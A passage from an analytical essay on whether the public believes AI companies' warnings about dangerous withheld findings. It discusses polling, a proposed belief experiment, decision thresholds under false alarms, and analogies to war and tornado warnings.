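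Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed the public's negative view of AI on a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry (quoted in Willison, August 2026). He did not think warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. His explanation is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in the answer and offered no measurement to support it.

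The most relevant question is whether people regard a company's claim of a dangerous secret finding as a sincere warning or as marketing, but no published poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked it. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This suggests that people want outside checks, but it doesn't show that they would believe the results.

Anthropic could easily add the question to its survey, which reached 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and which it plans to repeat. A sample that large has a random sampling error of less than half a percentage point, so the company could detect even a small change after its next announcement. An independent pollster would be better, since people may answer differently when the company they are judging asks the question.

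There also appears to be no published experiment on how a company's interests, or an outsider's approval, change belief in a withheld AI finding. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show everyone the same announcement, then tell some readers that the company is about to sell shares and others that an independent assessor has examined the secret evidence. They would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the British weather experiment. Under Bayes' rule, a strict outside review would greatly increase an ideal listener's belief in the finding, but nobody will know how closely real listeners match this until someone runs the experiment.

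### When people dismiss a justified warning

Lower belief does not always change what people should do. Suppose earlier false alarms reduce a listener's belief in a new warning from 43 to 27 per cent. If a software patch costs 1 per cent of the damage it would prevent, the listener should install it at both levels of belief. The drop changes the right decision only for precautions that cost between 27 and 43 per cent of the damage they would prevent. False alarms are therefore most likely to block expensive measures, such as keeping a valuable model off the market for a year, and should matter little for cheap ones.

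Heeding a warning can be expensive. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the American warnings in public, and later said that announcing an imminent invasion months ahead would have cost his country about $7 billion a month. Some Ukrainians replied that they would have moved their families to safety if he had been franker. He was weighing a loss to the whole economy against a danger that was greatest for people near the front, who had no chance to make the choice themselves.

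With AI, too, the people who misjudge a warning may not be the ones who suffer. If a company exaggerates a danger and the public later ignores an honest competitor's warning, the competitor loses credibility and the public loses protection, while the first company may already have sold its shares. A commentator who dismisses a real danger loses some reputation, but a hospital whose computers fail may have to turn patients away.

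Warning only when the evidence is overwhelming also has a drawback. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. They issued fewer false alarms, but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that the harm from false alarms and the benefit of earlier warnings were about equal, so they did not expect the Weather Service to save lives just by trading one error for the other.

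Missed alarms can make people more careful. In the British experiment, participants who had experienced disasters that came without warning offered the most for protection. But they had lost only imaginary points, and they always had another season to apply what they learned.
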